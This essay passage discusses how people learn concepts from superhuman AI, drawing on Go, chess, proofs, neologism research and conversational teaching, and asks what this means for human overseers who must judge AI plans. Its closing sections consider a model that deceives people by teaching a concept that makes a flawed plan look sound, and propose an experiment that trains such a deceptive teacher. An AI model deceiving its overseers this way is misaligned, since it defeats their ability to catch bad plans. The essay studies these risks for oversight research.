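Professional Go players adopted new corner sequences very quickly after strong programs became public in 2017. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) examines the first eight moves in each corner in nearly 70,000 professional games. The sequence that became most popular had almost never appeared before the programs were public, and it soon made up 18.7% of the total. The combined share of the four most common sequences rose from between 8 and 13% to as much as 37%. By the paper's measure of concentration, variety fell from the equivalent of about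 200 equally common sequences to about 20.

The best players changed their play the most. In 2021 the ten most common sequences made up 66.8% of those played by the top tenth of professionals and 52.6% of those played by the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues argue that only very good players can understand the programs' moves, because the programs don't explain them. That fits the subgroup result from the circuit trial, where the stronger learners gained from a short explanation. But the best players may also prepare more thoroughly. After 2017 the professionals spent less time on these sequences and more on later moves, as they would if they had memorized the sequences.

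A study of whole games suggests that players have adopted some of the programs' style without acquiring all of the skill behind it. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how far the fate of each part of the board depends on the others. They repeatedly added a stone at random to a position and used KataGo to see which areas became safer or weaker together. When many areas are strongly linked, a player can't settle one without affecting the rest.

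These links became stronger in professional games, with the largest rise between 2016 and 2019, and professionals now play positions more like those of the programs. The increase began around 2008, when programs were still much weaker than professionals, so AI may not be the whole cause. In balanced games, however, professionals make more errors as the middle game goes on, while a mixed group of AI programs seems to keep its error rate low. A player who has learned to leave many fights unresolved still has to calculate them. An overseer could have the same trouble with a plan whose general idea is familiar but whose details depend on each other.

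All these studies use a program's judgment in some way to assess people who learned from such programs. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) defends this by arguing that only a superhuman AI can measure how far people's decisions fall short of its own. The method is reasonable in Go, where their wins show how strong the programs are, but matches against a program would measure the players more directly. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, became the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game (천, 2026, *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*). He had a two-stone handicap, which is a substantial head start. If professionals played the same version of KataGo every few years, the handicap they needed would show how much they had learned, without counting agreement with the program as a success in itself.

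### Memorised chess

Chess professionals rely more obviously on memory. In *When machines take over*, Anicker (2025) analysed 271 hours of commentary on leading tournaments between 2013 and 2024. Players memorise long openings prepared by computer, often without understanding them well, and make mistakes soon after an opponent leaves the prepared line. One commentator at the 2024 world championship called the gap between players' computer preparation and their own understanding "terrible".

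This seems to contradict the Go result, in which replies to unexpected moves improved. But chess players can prepare further ahead than Go players. One grandmaster faced a computer-prepared sacrifice 18 moves into his favourite opening, whereas over half of Go games reach new positions before the tenth move. The evidence also differs, since Shin and colleagues scored millions of moves and Anicker relied largely on what players and commentators said.

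Chess players have learned ideas from AI as well as moves. Grandmasters used to consider it slow and risky to push the edge pawns early. AlphaZero did it often, and the strategy is now common among top players. Their games alone can't show whether they understand the strategy well or only know that it tends to work.

The commentators' habits are a more worrying model for oversight. Broadcasts show a bar with the chess program's evaluation of the position, and Anicker found that commentators immediately withdraw or soften an opinion when the bar moves against them. "Accuracy" in chess has come to mean agreement with the program. Commentators can safely defer because the program is nearly always right about chess, but an overseer who did the same would not protect against a bad plan.

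Learning from the same AI can also make people's opinions less independent. In a survey reported in *Mixture of Masters* (2026), 60% of the chess players who responded thought that heavy reliance on AI had made playing styles more alike. If every engineer learned about grids from one AI, a second engineer's approval would add little to the first.

### Proofs and plans

Mathematicians can learn from an AI with less risk. Suppose an AI found a proof that surprised experts, and two mathematicians then simplified it and strengthened the result. People can copy a proof without understanding it, but it would be hard for them to improve it. So if the mathematicians did most of the simplifying themselves, they would probably have understood the AI's idea.

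Mathematicians also have advantages the grid engineer lacks. A proof uses definitions that mathematicians share, and each step has to follow from earlier ones.

People can safely accept a proof without understanding it if it is written in a formal language, because a small program can check every step. Most plans can't be checked this way. A computer could confirm that switching off the line wouldn't overload any other line in a thousand simulated emergencies, but someone would still have to judge whether those were the right emergencies to test and whether the simulation behaves like the real grid.

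### New words for machine concepts

Where people lack a word for a concept the AI uses, they could invent one. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that familiar labels mislead. If part of a network responds to cheerful text and researchers call it the "sentiment" unit, they will tend to assume it matches the human idea of sentiment. A new word reminds them that they still have to find out what it means. A new word is also shorter than a paragraph of description, and people can combine it with other words.

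To create such a word, researchers add it to a language model's vocabulary and collect answers that share some quality. They then adjust only the numbers that represent the new word until a request for that kind of answer produces similar ones. The examples define the word, much as prototypes defined each concept for the grandmasters.

In a small experiment, Hewitt and colleagues made a word for the kind of answer that the language model Gemma scores highly. They had Gemma score several of its own answers to each question out of 5, then trained the word on the best and worst. Answers averaged 3.8 when the researchers asked for extremely good ones in this sense, and 3.2 when they asked for the opposite. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe, the "good" answer was effusive and the "not good" answer refused to help. A person can compare such answers to begin to guess which qualities Gemma scores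 highly.

One objection is that a long enough description in ordinary words would do as well. Hewitt and colleagues accept that it might, but think it would be too cumbersome to use. Another is that AI concepts will become more like human ones as models improve. They reply that a system which can do what people can't will probably have more unfamiliar concepts. The strongest objection, which they raise themselves, is that having a word for a concept doesn't mean understanding it. The engineer could learn to say that the line has "property 37" and still not know whether to switch it off.

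Asking the model to define the word might help. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) made new words for seven qualities, including brevity, flattery and incorrectness, and asked Gemma what each one meant. To check a definition, they put it into a request in place of the word and saw whether the answers changed in the same way. On average, the new words closed 92% of the gap between Gemma's ordinary answers and the training examples, and the longer definitions closed 83%.

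That is impressive, because nobody had given Gemma a definition. But the check shows only that the definition works on a model. For the word that produced incorrect answers, one of Gemma's definitions described incomplete or meaningless text, "like a digital shrug". A person who read this would expect gibberish and might not recognise a clear, confident, wrong answer.

Gemma offered a stranger synonym, "lack", for the word that meant single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", its average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's median from 37 sentences to 4. Both models evidently treat "lack" as a request to be brief, although no person would. Two AI systems can therefore agree on what a word means while a human overseer misunderstands them both.

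The missing human test would be easy to run. Researchers could give people a model's definition of a quality, show them pairs of new answers and ask which answer in each pair has that quality. They should begin with known qualities such as brevity, then try one that comes from the model, such as Gemma's concept of a good answer.

### Models that teach by conversation

AlphaZero's students couldn't ask it questions. Players who review their games with ordinary Go programs have a similar complaint, and a commenter on the essay *how go players disempower themselves to ai* thinks the programs are worse for reviewing games because they are so strong. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a language model should teach people about its own concepts in conversation. The model would track what the learner knows, offer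 help without being asked, and adjust its explanations over many turns.

They imagine a version of AlphaZero that can talk. It finds that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow positional play, introduces a concept under a new name such as "super_chess_37", and sets puzzles just beyond what the player can do alone. The player can ask why an ordinary move fails. The grandmasters had none of this help, which might have let them find the limits of a concept.

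Kim and colleagues have not tested such a teacher, but there is some evidence that language models can work out what a learner needs. In *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026) gave models a map with points to collect and the route that a simulated learner had taken. Each model could reveal one path that the learner might not know about. Most models chose as if they were inferring the gaps in the learner's knowledge, while human teachers more often relied on simple rules such as pointing to the largest reward. This was easy to teach because the models had the whole map, and a concept that a model uses but can't describe would be much harder.

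Kim and colleagues discuss that objection and several others. One is that models often can't explain why they succeed or fail, just as native speakers can't recite the grammar they use. They suggest that teacher and learner could work out the reasons together by trying hypothetical cases, which is close to what a CTA interviewer does. Another is that every conversation is different, so it is hard to repeat an experiment or tell which part of the teaching worked. To address this, they propose using language models as stand-in learners during development. The "lack" example suggests some caution, since a stand-in may understand an explanation that people don't.

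The most serious objection is that a model might deceive people. Kim and colleagues accept that conversation may not work in that case, and recommend examining the network directly when the stakes are high. They also suggest combining the two methods by questioning a model while altering its internal activity. If the AI recommends switching off the line because of the weather, researchers could suppress the activity that represents the weather. If the recommendation stayed the same, the explanation would probably be false or incomplete. This depends on finding the right activity to suppress, and the proposal is still a thought experiment.

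### Agreement and error detection

Kim and colleagues suggest two ways to test whether someone has learned a machine concept. The learner can predict how the machine would classify new examples, or can use the concept to do something better, such as winning more chess games. An overseer must also be able to reject the AI's bad plans. Someone who predicts the AI's judgments perfectly will also predict its mistakes, and may approve them.

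The two can easily differ. In an invented example, an overseer reviews 100 plans that an AI recommended, of which 80 are sound and 20 are flawed.

| | Accepts sound plans | Rejects flawed plans | Agrees with the AI | Decides correctly | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before teaching | 60 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 70% | 70% | 0.67 |
| After learning to trust the AI | 76 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 92% | 80% | 0.80 |
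| After learning the concept | 68 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 72% | 84% | 1.88 |

An overseer who has only learned to trust the AI agrees with it far more often. Correct decisions also rise from 70% to 80%, simply because most of the plans are sound, but the overseer now lets through 16 flawed plans instead of 10. The measure d′ (pronounced "d-prime") shows how well someone tells flawed plans from sound ones, separately from how willing they are to say no:

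d′ = z(share of flawed plans rejected) − z(share of sound plans rejected)

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Trust barely changes d′, while learning the concept nearly triples it.

None of this evidence shows whether people who learn from an AI become better at catching its errors. The AlphaZero study measured agreement with AlphaZero's moves, and Ai and colleagues measured how good people's own choices were. The Go and chess studies don't test this either, because professionals choose moves and don't review an AI's recommendations.

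Researchers could test this with a task whose right answer eventually becomes clear, such as finding faults in equipment. One group would study the AI's plans alone, a second would also get its explanations, and a third would get explanations of the same length with nothing useful in them. All three groups would then judge new plans, some of them flawed, while the AI argued for each with equal confidence. The arguments are important because an AI that is mistaken about a plan will usually defend it.

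The researchers would need about 385 judgments of flawed plans per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share rejected. If each person judged 20 flawed plans, each group would need about 20 people, and probably more because one person's judgments tend to resemble each other. Researchers have already run trials at least this large on teaching by AI.

Choosing the flaws would be harder. Researchers could take a sound plan and change one step so that it fails, but they would mostly think of mistakes that people already understand. Plans containing the AI's own honest mistakes would be more realistic, though a very capable AI might produce few of them. Deliberate deception needs a separate test, because an AI could teach people a concept that makes a bad plan look good. Researchers could train a teacher model to do this and see how many overseers notice, with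 and without information about the network's internal activity.
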